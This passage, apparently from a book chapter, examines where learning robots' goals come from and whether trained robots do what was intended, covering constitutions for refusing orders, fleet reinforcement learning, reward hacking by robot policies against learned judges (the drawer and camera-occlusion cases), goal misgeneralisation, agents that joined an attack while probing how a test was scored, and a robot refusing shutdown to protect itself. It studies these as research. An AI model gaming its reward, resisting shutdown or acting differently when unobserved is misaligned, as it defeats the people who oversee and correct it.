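Asimov's laws don't make this distinction. If a robot judged that somebody would come to harm once it was off, the first law would require it to keep running, overriding the second law's requirement to obey an order to shut down. Ahn and colleagues removed this problem by deleting the clause about inaction. But they also ranked self-protection above obedience, so a robot that took the rule literally could refuse an order that would lead to its destruction. This mattered little in practice because the stop button worked regardless of the language model's output.

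The distinction is harder to apply once a robot is in the middle of a task. If it is carrying a person downstairs, cutting the power could make it drop them, so it should put the person down first. But a robot that is allowed to delay stopping until it judges that stopping is safe has some room to resist. Designers can reduce this room by fixing in advance what a safe stop is and how long it may take. It also matters who is trying to stop the robot. The car that ignores a toddler can still be corrected if a parent or a remote operator can stop it.

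Refusing an order can also do harm. An owner who can't get out of bed may depend on a robot to bring medicine, and a robot that wrongly classes the medicine as dangerous could seriously hurt the owner by leaving it on the shelf. The off-switch game assigns switching off a value of zero only as a baseline, which doesn't mean that nobody suffers.

### Choosing the rules

Somebody has to decide which orders a robot should refuse, and Sermanet and colleagues don't propose one constitution for everyone. A factory might want its robots to freeze when people come near, while a hospital needs robots that can work beside people. One of the generated rules told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit some healthcare settings. People can also disagree on moral grounds. In a live trial, the model objected to cutting an egg on the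 grounds that it was a living thing, and some people would agree. The group suggests that people vote on what they find desirable, and that each organisation check its constitution with the people it will affect. Without that check, visitors, patients and neighbours would have no say in the rules.

Defenders of constitutions reply that people can read a written rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a network's weights. This advantage shrinks as the rules get longer. The best-scoring constitution has about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. But very short rules leave most of the interpretation to the model, and so to whoever trained it. A compromise looks possible, since a constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, only two points below the best.

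Lawmakers could also treat a robot's refusal of orders separately from people's ability to stop it. Turner, a lawyer who has written on rules for robots, discusses a possible "kill switch" law requiring AI systems to have a mechanism for safely interrupting them. Such a law could leave open which orders a robot should refuse, while requiring that no robot prevent an authorised person from stopping it.

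## Where a learning robot's goals come from

Samuel thought every goal in a machine ultimately comes from its programmer. People who think learning takes robots beyond their makers' control doubt that this still holds once a robot improves by trial and error. People who think robots serve whoever controls them agree with Samuel that the goals are human, but ask whose they are, since the person who trains a robot and the person who owns it may want different things. Those who want robots to refuse some orders can accept any of these views, but they too need to know how people give a robot a goal and who can replace it later.

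A goal here means a standard that separates success from failure. Samuel set this standard himself by choosing the sign of one term in his program's score. In a robot like NEO, it could come from at least three sources: the recordings the policy imitates, the user's instruction, and the test that decides which attempts count as successes. Different people usually control these sources. Three systems published between November 2025 and October 2026 help show what each source contributes, because their makers describe the training in enough detail to tell who decided what.

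### From pretraining to practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a VLA from Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes software for robots. It folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes. A two-armed robot that folds shirts with it depends on decisions at six steps:

1. Google trained a model called Gemma 3 on text and images. Physical Intelligence built its policy on Gemma 3 and trained it further on web data and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot. The two companies chose the data.
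2. Operators demonstrated the particular task, and so chose which ways of folding the policy would imitate.
3. The user gives a short instruction, such as "make me an espresso". The model generates a next step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then the movements for it. The user therefore chooses the task but not the steps.
4. The robot practises. An operator watches some of the attempts and decides when to take over.
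5. Human raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and the group combines these into one label, success or failure. In the simplest laundry task, success means that a T-shirt or a pair of shorts is folded and on the stack in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds.
6. Engineers retrain the policy on everything collected so far and put the new version on the robots. They go back to the pretrained version each time, because they found that this helps to prevent drift over several rounds.

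According to *Physical AI* (2026), working in rounds lets engineers check between updates whether an improvement holds up on a physical robot.

A simple formula turns the success label into a reward. The robot loses one point for every time step except the last, when it loses nothing if the attempt succeeded and a large number of points if it failed. Any success therefore scores higher than a failure, and a quick success scores higher than a slow one, but nobody tells the robot how to save time. Samuel had similarly built his program to favor quick wins.

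A label for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements helped. The group therefore trained a second network to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain before success. If it predicts 600 steps, and 50 steps later predicts 500, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those movements were better than expected. Training attaches the words "Advantage: positive" to movements that score above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest, and the policy learns to produce both kinds. When the engineers deploy the robot, they ask for the positive kind.

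Movements from a human correction always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. This assumes that experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues admit that experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. A smaller experiment with a single orange T-shirt is more useful for finding out where the goal comes from. The group laid the shirt flat in a position from which the policy trained on demonstrations often folded it wrongly, for instance with the collar facing down. The group then counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any new demonstrations or corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

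In this experiment, the robots produced the movements and people decided which folds passed. If the raters had passed only folds with the collar down, the same procedure would presumably have taught the robots to fold shirts that way.

But the test could only select from what the robot already did some of the time. Apart from human interventions, the policy finds new movements only through its own randomness, which Amin and colleagues call a relatively naïve way to explore. If no attempt had ended with the collar up, there would have been no success to learn from. So the demonstrations still mattered after practice began, because they largely determined what the robot would try.

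### How practice changes the method

Physical Intelligence's robots wait for their engineers between rounds. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shortened the wait to less than a minute. Sixteen two-armed Agibot robots shared one policy and practised eight tasks. Four involved restocking grocery shelves, coolers and freezers. The other four, which took three to five minutes each, were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes in a box. This is fleet learning in the full sense, because every robot sent its attempts to a central computer, which kept training the policy and sent all of them a new version every 50 training steps. In one eight-hour run, the median time between publishing a version and a robot loading it was 38 seconds. People set this schedule, but the published procedure has no step at which a person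 approves an individual update.

More than one company had shaped the policy before this practice began. The team took an earlier Physical Intelligence model, which uses a Google model to process images and language, and trained it on about 337 hours of demonstrations. They then added 128 hours of good and bad attempts by older policies, and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored how the tasks could go wrong. All 188 of those hours counted as failure in training.

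The instruction for each long task was one short phrase, such as "Make Tea". The reward was 1 if the attempt ended in success and 0 otherwise. A robot that did everything right for four minutes and then dropped the last cup could therefore get the same reward as one that never found the teapot.

To learn from one number at the end, the system has to estimate how much each movement helped. A network called a critic does this by estimating Q(s, a), the reward that the robot can expect if it makes movement a in situation s. With a reward of 1 for success, Q is roughly the chance of succeeding, reduced for delay. People built in a preference for speed here too, by multiplying the eventual reward by 0.9999 for each time step. At 30 steps a second, this makes a success four minutes away worth only about half as much as an immediate one.

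The policy then shifts towards movements with a high Q by this rule:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The rule multiplies each old probability by exp(Q/λ), then scales the results so they add up to 1. The number λ determines how much weight the critic's estimates have relative to the old probabilities.

Suppose that the robot can lift a teapot by the handle or by the body. It now uses the handle with probability 0.9 and the body with probability 0.1, because that is what most of the demonstrators did. But the handle is awkward for its gripper, so the critic gives that method a Q of 0.5 and gives the other a Q of 1.0. With λ = 0.25:

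- the handle gets 0.9 × exp(2) = 0.9 × 7.39 = 6.65;
- the body gets 0.1 × exp(4) = 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46;
- the two add up to 12.11, so the new probabilities are 6.65 / 12.11 ≈ 0.55 and 5.46 / 12.11 ≈ 0.45.

The robot used to lift the teapot by its body one time in ten, and now does so nearly half the time. No person decided that it should, and the test of success is still whether the robot made the tea.

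(All the numbers in the example are invented, including λ. Wang and colleagues set λ to 2, which would move the probabilities only to about 0.875 and 0.125. But each choice in their system covers about one second of movement, so a four-minute task contains some 240 choices, and small shifts can add up.)

In this system, π_old is a fixed policy, not the most recent one. The team trained it on demonstrations before any reinforcement learning, so every update starts from what people showed the robot. If the demonstrations make a movement a million times less likely than the alternatives, multiplying its probability by 54.6 instead of 7.39 will still leave it very unlikely. People also choose λ, and a large λ keeps the robot's behavior close to the demonstrations. These limits aren't strict, because the network only approximates the rule, but they let engineers decide how far practice can take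 the robot from what it was shown.

Q is the weak point because it is only an estimate. If the critic wrongly predicted that lifting the teapot by its body would always work, training would favour that grip until enough failures had corrected the estimate. To guard against this, the group trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, and it makes the estimates more cautious where past outcomes varied widely.

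After four hours, in which the fleet collected about 60 hours of practice, the average score was 95%, compared with 76% for the policy that had only imitated demonstrations and 88% for the policy that had learned from all the stored data but hadn't yet practised. The 95% combines success rates from the grocery tasks, where the robot either succeeded or failed, with partial-credit scores from the long tasks, where trained evaluators gave each sub-step 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The project used a different definition of success in training. A robot that brewed the tea well but failed to serve it would have scored most of the points in the evaluation and nothing in training.

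### Learning from the fleet's own successes

In both systems an operator could still take over and show the robot a better movement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a method, Collective Experience Learning, that needs no such corrections once the starting policy is ready. In its largest trial, 96 Agibot robots learned to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in their places in a box and close the lid. Operators labelled each attempt a success or a failure and reset the table.

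The method has no critic. It works by replaying successes:

1. Successful attempts from all the robots go into a shared store.
2. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of it from just before the end.
3. It searches the store for the ten successful attempts that contain the most similar stretch, comparing camera images and the positions of the joints.
4. Training imitates those stretches more often. It never imitates the movements in the failed attempt.

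If one robot keeps bending the cable against the edge of the box, for example, the whole fleet trains more on successful cable packing, including by other robots. With 16 robots, a policy trained this way succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 64.2% when training sampled the successes evenly. With eight robots, the policy was worse at packing phones after practice than before. The paper suggests that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures.

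With 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120). The trials used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the policy hadn't merely adapted to the quirks of particular machines.

People had done most of the teaching before this stage. Averaged over five tasks, policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 36.3% of the time, and human corrections raised this to 81%. Learning from the fleet's own attempts added the last 16 points. The final policies succeeded about 17 points more often than six people who steered the same kind of robot through the same tasks. As with Samuel's program, the skill can't all have come from people, although people set the standard for measuring it.

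People also had to apply the standard. On the day of the 96-robot run, the robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30. Operators supplied the labels, and all the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

Operators who pass or fail phone boxes have little discretion because someone else wrote the criteria, but their labels determine what the whole fleet imitates. If they regularly passed boxes with the manual upside down, the 96 robots would probably learn to pack it that way, and the policy's measured success rate would still be high.

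The three systems divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Amin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the starting policy learns from | Web data, many robots' demonstrations, demonstrations of the task | A Physical Intelligence model, demonstrations, old attempts, deliberate failures | A Physical Intelligence model, demonstrations, human corrections |
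| What it imitates or learns from in practice | Its own attempts and operators' corrections | Its own attempts and operators' corrections | Its own successful attempts |
| Whether an attempt succeeded | Human raters | A success or failure label at the end | Operators |
| Which movements to favour | A network that predicts the remaining steps | A critic that estimates Q | Software that matches failures with successes |
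| When a new version goes out | Engineers, after each round | Software, every 50 training steps | Software, at intervals that people set |

### When a model judges success

Labelling thousands of attempts a day is expensive, and Amin and colleagues list having a model do it among the ways to improve their system. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an earlier version of this idea, from 2025, in which Seyed Kamyar Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues had a model predict how many steps a robot still needed to finish its task. They built a reward and a success detector from these predictions so that a fleet could practise with little human supervision.

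Such a judge might predict 40 remaining steps before a movement and 30 after it, then give the movement a reward of 10. It would count the attempt as a success once its prediction got close to zero. Nobody has to look at the shirt, but people still have some influence, because they choose the task and the examples from which the judge learns what a finished task looks like.

A network that predicts remaining steps also helps to train Physical Intelligence's laundry robot, but human raters decide which attempts succeed. If the network overrates a sloppy fold, the raters will mark the attempt as a failure, and the next round of training will correct the network. But if the network also decides which attempts succeed, its mistake becomes part of the definition of success. The robot will then get better at sloppy folding, and its measured success rate will rise.

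The kind of error matters more than the number. A judge that was wrong about 2% of the attempts in the 96-robot run would have mislabelled nearly 200 of them. If the errors were random, they would probably do little harm to training, because the judge would still reject most sloppy folds. If the judge instead made the same number of errors by passing every shirt with a crease at the back, the robots would learn to leave the crease.

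Engineers can also train a policy in a world model, which predicts what would happen if the robot made a certain movement. The policy can then practise without damaging real objects. *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors to get inflated estimates of its own reward, which is a form of reward hacking. If the world model wrongly predicts that a mug stays upright when the robot lets go of it early, the policy will learn to let go early. The paper concludes that world models are useful for comparing possible movements, predicting risks and producing extra data, but can't replace measuring what physically happened.

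Part of a goal can also come from the training data of NEO's World Model, because the model's video of the task has to include details that the request didn't specify. If an owner says "clear the table" and there is a half-finished jigsaw on it, whether the jigsaw is still there at the end of the video depends on the model, and therefore on its training data. A new cleaner wouldn't know what the owner wanted done with the jigsaw either, but could usually tell that they should ask.

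In all of these cases the goal still comes from people, though there are more steps between the person and the robot. People choose examples, the examples train a judge, and the judge trains the policy. Samuel could fairly say that the robot did not originate its goal. His critics could reply that each step can change the goal slightly, and that nobody checks the result.

### When the robot generates the goal

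A robot with a machine judge still works on a task that somebody named. In the open-ended learning that van Lier and colleagues discuss, nobody names it. A version that looks for growing competence could work like this:

1. While moving about, the robot records changes that it has caused, such as one bowl ending up inside another. Each recorded outcome becomes a possible goal.
2. It tries each goal several times and keeps track of its success rate.
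3. It chooses the goal on which its success rate is rising fastest.
4. It trains its policy with a reward for reaching that goal.
5. When progress slows down, it switches to another goal. By then its new skill may have caused new outcomes, which join the list.

Suppose the robot's success rate has risen from 20% to 50% at stacking bowls and from 96% to 97% at opening a drawer, but has stayed at 0% at balancing a spoon on its end. The robot practises with the bowls because it is improving fastest at stacking them. Once it can stack them nearly every time, its progress falls towards zero and it moves on to another task. If a stack of bowls happens to let it reach a shelf, it may practise with the things on the shelf next.

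Designers often have robots seek competence rather than surprise. A robot that sought out whatever it couldn't predict might stop in front of a television showing static, because the next picture would always be a surprise. A robot that seeks progress would leave, because it would make no progress there.

People still decide a good deal when a robot chooses its own goals. Its designers tell it to learn as much as possible, write the rule it uses to choose goals, decide what it can sense and remember, and choose its surroundings, such as a room with bowls instead of knives. Van Lier and colleagues say that a robot's intended purpose limits the settings in which it works, but that designers still can't fully anticipate what it will learn there. The researchers also set aside the choice of final goals, which they regard as a mark of human autonomy.

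But that assignment is a poor guide to what the robot will do. Almost anything a robot could do in a kitchen is consistent with "learn as much as possible", whereas very little of it would pass the test for making tea.

It is therefore more useful to compare these systems by how many outcomes the human part of the goal excludes than to divide them by whether their goals come from humans. The orange T-shirt goal, with the collar centred and facing up, excludes the most outcomes, and open-ended learning excludes the fewest. A robot that tidies a home on a spoken request would fall somewhere in between, and its exact position would depend on who or what judged the result.

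The laundry robots and the two fleets all have a human test of success. They are much stronger evidence about what engineers build than the conceptual case for open-ended learning is.

### Tests that are easy to write

In those three systems, Samuel's successors have the stronger argument about where goals come from. The robots learned methods that nobody had chosen, and in one case became better than the people who taught them, but people defined success throughout. Those people are harder to identify than Samuel's single programmer. They include employees of Google and Physical Intelligence, the demonstrators, whoever wrote the criteria and the operators who applied them. The third view also matters in practice, because whoever can change the success test can change what an entire fleet learns without steering or breaking into a single robot.

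The owner has little influence over a learning robot's goals. An instruction such as "Make Tea" selects a standard that the robot learned in training, and an owner who wants tea made differently would need some way to change that standard.

But the researchers picked tasks where people could readily agree on success, such as whether a phone is in its slot. Two people who share a living room may disagree about whether it is tidy, and when a robot keeps somebody company, there is no moment at which an operator could mark the attempt a success. In such cases someone has to invent a substitute that a rater or a model can check, such as clear surfaces or a smile. The laundry and phone-packing results don't show how well such a substitute would match what people wanted, because those tasks didn't need one.

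The trials were also too short to show whether a robot's aims shift over months of updates. Wang's fleet practised for four hours, and the phone packers' longest reported run lasted a day. Physical Intelligence's engineers seem to take drift seriously, since they habitually go back to the pretrained version, but they were guarding against a loss of performance, which is only one way a policy can change.

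None of the three papers reports a robot that persistently pursued something outside its test, but this is weak evidence that it can't happen, since the researchers were measuring success and speed. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations also report how often people had to intervene and how many safety incidents occurred. Those figures would reveal more about harm, though a robot with a slightly wrong aim might cause no incident while anyone was watching. If NEO puts the unopened letters in a drawer, the room looks tidy that evening and a rater would probably pass the robot's work. The owner may not discover the mistake until a reminder arrives for a bill that was in the pile.

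## Whether trained robots do what was intended

NEO could have put the letters in the drawer for any of three reasons. It may have misidentified them as old magazines, which the owner does keep there. That would be an error, because the robot failed by the standard its trainers used. Or the model that scored its practice attempts may have passed every room with clear surfaces, so hiding things scored as well as sorting them. That would be reward hacking. Or the model may have scored every attempt correctly, but the practice rooms contained nothing that anyone would miss, so clearing surfaces and tidying properly had the same result. If the policy learned to clear surfaces, nobody could have noticed until the robot encountered a pile of bills. This would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

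Engineers need to know why a robot failed, because the remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. More practice should reduce plain errors, but if the reward is faulty, more practice makes the robot better at earning it in the wrong way. If the reward is sound but the policy has learned the wrong goal, training has to include situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

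### Plain errors and how they add up

In the example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would have to get 99.99% right, and a thousand such robots would still make a thousand mistakes a day. Longer chores are more likely to fail. If a chore takes 50 movements and any mistake spoils it, a robot that is 99% accurate completes it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

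This arithmetic treats mistakes as independent and equally serious. In practice many are harmless, because a robot that misses a mug can reach for it again. Others come in clusters, since a smear on the camera can spoil every movement until somebody wipes it off. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an error at an early stage, such as perception, also affects the stages that follow. The paper mentions a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. Reports attributed this to a malfunction, and nothing in the account suggests that the robot was pursuing a goal.

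Researchers often measure errors in simulation. LIBERO, a widely used test for VLAs, is a set of tasks in which a simulated arm moves bowls, bottles and other household objects. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 of these tasks, first as usual and then with one of 22 disturbances, such as a blurred camera, a delayed command or a misspelt instruction. Each model made 200 normal attempts and 13,200 disturbed ones. Depending on the model, the success rate was 79–97% normally and 40–63% with disturbances.

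Blocking part of the camera's view lowered the models' success rates the most, to about a third of their usual level on average. Adding extra objects to the scene lowered them the least. The models also had different weaknesses. Motion blur, for example, cut one model's success rate to 2% of its usual level and another's to 69%.

These figures don't predict how often a robot would fail in a home, because Chen and colleagues gave every disturbance the same weight. In a real home, some might occur daily and others never. Still, a buyer who saw only the normal scores would expect too much of the robot.

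### Reward hacking, from a simulated hand to a real drawer

The best-known robot example dates from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind were training systems on human judgements. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A program estimated the reward function that best explained these choices, and the system practised to increase that reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot meant to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

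*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this among 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, and says that such training can lead a model to "deceptively shape" what a person sees. But this case doesn't establish deception. People chose clips that looked like grasping, and training made the behaviour that produced them more frequent, which could have happened without the policy representing the person at all.

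Replacing the person with a trained judge doesn't remove the problem. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warned that a policy may reach situations unlike any in the judge's training data and be wrongly judged successful there. Its remedy was to ask the user about a modest number of situations during training.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CriticHack*. In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. The group then trained it further with rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9.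 When the simulator instead computed the reward from the true state of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

The explanation uses the same kind of rule as Wang's fleet of Agibot robots, but with the reward r in place of Q and β in place of λ, so the multiplier is roughly exp(r/β). On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures, where the arm mostly achieved little. If β is 0.5 (an invented value) and every attempt gets the average score for its kind:

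- successes get 17.2 × exp(1.28) = 17.2 × 3.60 = 61.9;
- wrong-drawer failures get 14.1 × exp(1.22) = 14.1 × 3.39 = 47.8;
- other failures get 68.7 × exp(0.36) = 68.7 × 1.43 = 98.2.

After rescaling, successes make up 30% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures 23% and other failures 47%. For this to happen, Robometer only has to score the wrong drawer above the average attempt, not above the right drawer.

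Two common checks missed the fault. The first is whether the success rate rises during training, and it did. The second is how often the judge scores a success above a failure. Robometer did this 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is little better than chance. The overall figure was high because many failed attempts achieved nothing and were easy to score low.

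The group then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training. The starting policy had a wrong-drawer failure in 8.3% of attempts, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained with the true reward in 10%. The gap between the last two is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. All training took place in simulation.

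Luo and colleagues could also predict the fault, because the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and the judge's scores for them. In a second task, the arm had to stack one of two cubes on a block, and they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell to zero.

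Their repair redraws the frames before Robometer scores them, moving every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original position. Pulling out the upper drawer then earns less than an average attempt. Policies trained this way had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of attempts on the real arm and succeeded about as often as before. But the repair needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, so it wouldn't help a robot that practises in a real kitchen.

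*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes training a physical robot to put a lid on a pot. A general vision-language model judged the robot's attempts and often passed failed ones, and the resulting policy was much weaker than one trained with a hand-written test of success. When the researchers used demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt, the policy did about as well as with the hand-written test. This shows that a bad judge can weaken a policy, but the weaker policy may have learned from wrong labels without finding a particular way to exploit the judge.

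Some robots now plan with general language models, so the behavior of software agents that use such models is relevant. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) attributes this mainly to an effort to understand how the test was scored. No robot was involved, and the incident doesn't show what a language model would do when planning for a robot.

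### Goals that matched only in training

A policy can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is always correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places. They counted an attempt as goal misgeneralisation only if the character missed the coin and still reached the end. If it died or got stuck, they counted the attempt as a failure of capability, which this section calls a plain error.

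*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, and the character typically ignored it and ran to the end. Varying the coin's position within only the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough to correct the goal, and the character learned to find the coin anywhere in the level.

A policy with the wrong goal can still succeed often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a character trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.1% of the altered levels, presumably because it often lay on the way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the paper suggests that the trained one may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Judging only by the success rate, an observer might have thought the character was trying to get the coin but often failing.

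### The instruction or the familiar scene

LIBERO resembles the original CoinRun levels because most of its scenes come with only one task, so a policy that recognises the scene can often do the task without using the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) removed the instructions. π0.5, an earlier model from the company behind the laundry robot, still completed 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 96.9% with instructions. Another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 69.1% without instructions.

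*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found that they largely ignored their instructions. When the instruction named a different target, for instance tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to go on doing the original task. This explains why rewording the instruction without changing the task did less harm than almost any other change, a result that could otherwise have suggested that the models understood language well.

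Fang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote 50 new tasks that the arm could do in familiar scenes, and recorded whether it did the new task or the one from training:

| Model | Did the new task | Did the training task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one group of tasks, removing the object used in the training task raised the models' average success at the new task from 20% to 40%. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) found a similar gap. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at new tasks in the same scenes. When the instruction named a new destination for an object, the model failed in all 260 attempts.

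This looks like goal misgeneralisation, since "do what this scene calls for" and "do what the instruction says" led to the same behaviour in training. But some of the policies may not have learned anything as flexible as a goal. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they moved objects by more than a short distance, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. A policy that had learned the goal of putting the bottle in the basket would have reached for it in its new place, whereas these models had learned something closer to a habit. π0.5 tolerated about twice the displacement before it failed too.

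Engineers can partly correct the habit without retraining the policy. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction (a₁) and one from the camera images alone (a₀), then exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose the gripper would move 10 centimetres left, towards the familiar bowl, based on the images alone, but only 8 with the instruction added. The instruction has shifted the movement 2 centimetres to the right. With ω = 3, that shift becomes 6 centimetres, so the gripper moves 4 centimetres left. In simulation, with the version that worked best, which uses a separately trained model for a₀, π0.5 did the new task it was told to do 21.7% of the time, but still did the training task more often, 36.2% of the time. The method also raised success in tests on real robots, by 17.2% on average.

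Newer models score higher on LIBERO-Plus and perform much better when the camera is moved or the background is changed. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the models in the original test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for another recent model, ABot-M0, which wasn't trained on the altered scenes. But π0.5 did badly on Fang's test. The language part of LIBERO-Plus rewords the instruction without changing the task, so a policy can still pass by ignoring the instruction.

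All of these models had trained on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes, so the results may exaggerate the problem for robots trained on more varied data. But other training sets can also lack variety. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of VLA training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. An owner could test a household robot by asking for something unusual in a familiar room, such as the cup behind the one it always fetches.

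### What further training can take away

A robot that does what people intended may stop doing so after an update. A neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so training that improves one can damage another. For example, if the new training data includes no one standing close to the robot, the training doesn't reinforce slowing down near people. The robot may lose that behaviour, and a test of only the new task won't detect the loss.

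Hou and Zhao saw skills disappear in this way when they trained π0.5 further on 16 of their new tasks together with the 40 original ones. Its success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%, and it got no better on the new tasks overall. When they trained it on the 16 new tasks alone, its success on those tasks fell from 26.2% to 6.2%, apparently because the policy lost familiar patterns that had sometimes happened to fit them.

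Neither Hou and Zhao nor the fleet experiments tested whether robots kept their safe habits, and losing a skill isn't the same as losing a safeguard. The drawer experiment comes closer, since further training nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures on the real arm. But that policy had picked up a fault rather than lost a safeguard, and it wasn't reliable before the further training.

Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless examples could make models more willing to answer harmful requests. The finding could matter for a robot whose language model decides which orders to refuse, but it doesn't show that a movement policy would lose its caution. A maker could check for that by repeating the same safety tests before each update, though this would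 be difficult in a system like Wang's, where robots loaded new versions within a minute.

### Defective engineering or goals nobody chose

People on Samuel's side can call these failures defective engineering. Robometer was inaccurate on drawer tasks, LIBERO had too few tasks for each scene, and the coin was always in the same place. Each fault goes back to someone's choice, and in several cases a different choice removed it. People on Wiener's side reply that nobody chose "open whichever drawer moves" or "run to the right" as a goal, and that Robometer passed the usual checks while the fault was growing.

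Both accounts of how the behaviour arose can be true, because defective training can produce a goal that nobody chose. The disagreement that remains is about what the robot has learned and whether ordinary repairs will be enough. Some observations would help to settle it:

- **Another route to the same result.** If somebody blocks the usual way to an unwanted result and the robot finds another, it is behaving as if it has a goal. The arm that grasped at empty air did not do this. The CoinRun character did something more like it, since it crossed unfamiliar levels to reach the right-hand end.
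- **A repair that lasts.** If better data or a better reward removes the fault, and it stays away in new situations, there is little reason to call it more than a defect. If the robot later produces the same unwanted result by a new method, Wiener's side has the better explanation. Luo and colleagues' repair held on a real arm, but with the same drawer task.
- **Different behaviour when nobody is watching.** A robot that sorted letters in front of a rater and hid them otherwise would be hard to explain as clumsy or badly calibrated. It would at least have learned to tell the two situations apart. None of these experiments compared the two.

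So far the robot experiments fit Samuel's side better. The unwanted behaviour was mostly a task from training or a near miss that the judge scored too highly, and researchers could often trace it to the data or the reward. But this doesn't help an owner much, because a robot that fetches the soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce is following the people who recorded the demonstrations instead of the person who gave the instruction.

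1X could lock the drawer, put a letter tray on the table and ask NEO to tidy up again. If NEO keeps tugging at the drawer, it has probably learned a habit. If it uses the tray, the first incident was more likely a plain error. If it pushes the letters under a sofa cushion, its goal seems to be clear surfaces, and 1X could then run a recording through the model that scored NEO's practice. A passing score would point to a faulty reward, while a failing score would mean that the reward was probably sound and the practice rooms had been too simple.

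## Who can stop, change or take over a robot in use

To keep NEO from hiding more letters, someone has to stop the robot, steer it or change its policy, even once the cause is known. Different people hold these powers. Anyone nearby may be able to press an emergency stop. A teleoperator can take over the robot's movements. The maker can send new software, run part of the system on its own computers, collect data from the robot and end the service.

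All of these except the emergency stop normally work over a network, so an owner who disconnects a robot shuts out most other controllers at once, but may also lose much of what they paid for. People usually mean the emergency stop when they say that somebody can always pull the plug, but using it on a two-legged robot is less simple than that suggests.

### Why cutting the power is a poor stop

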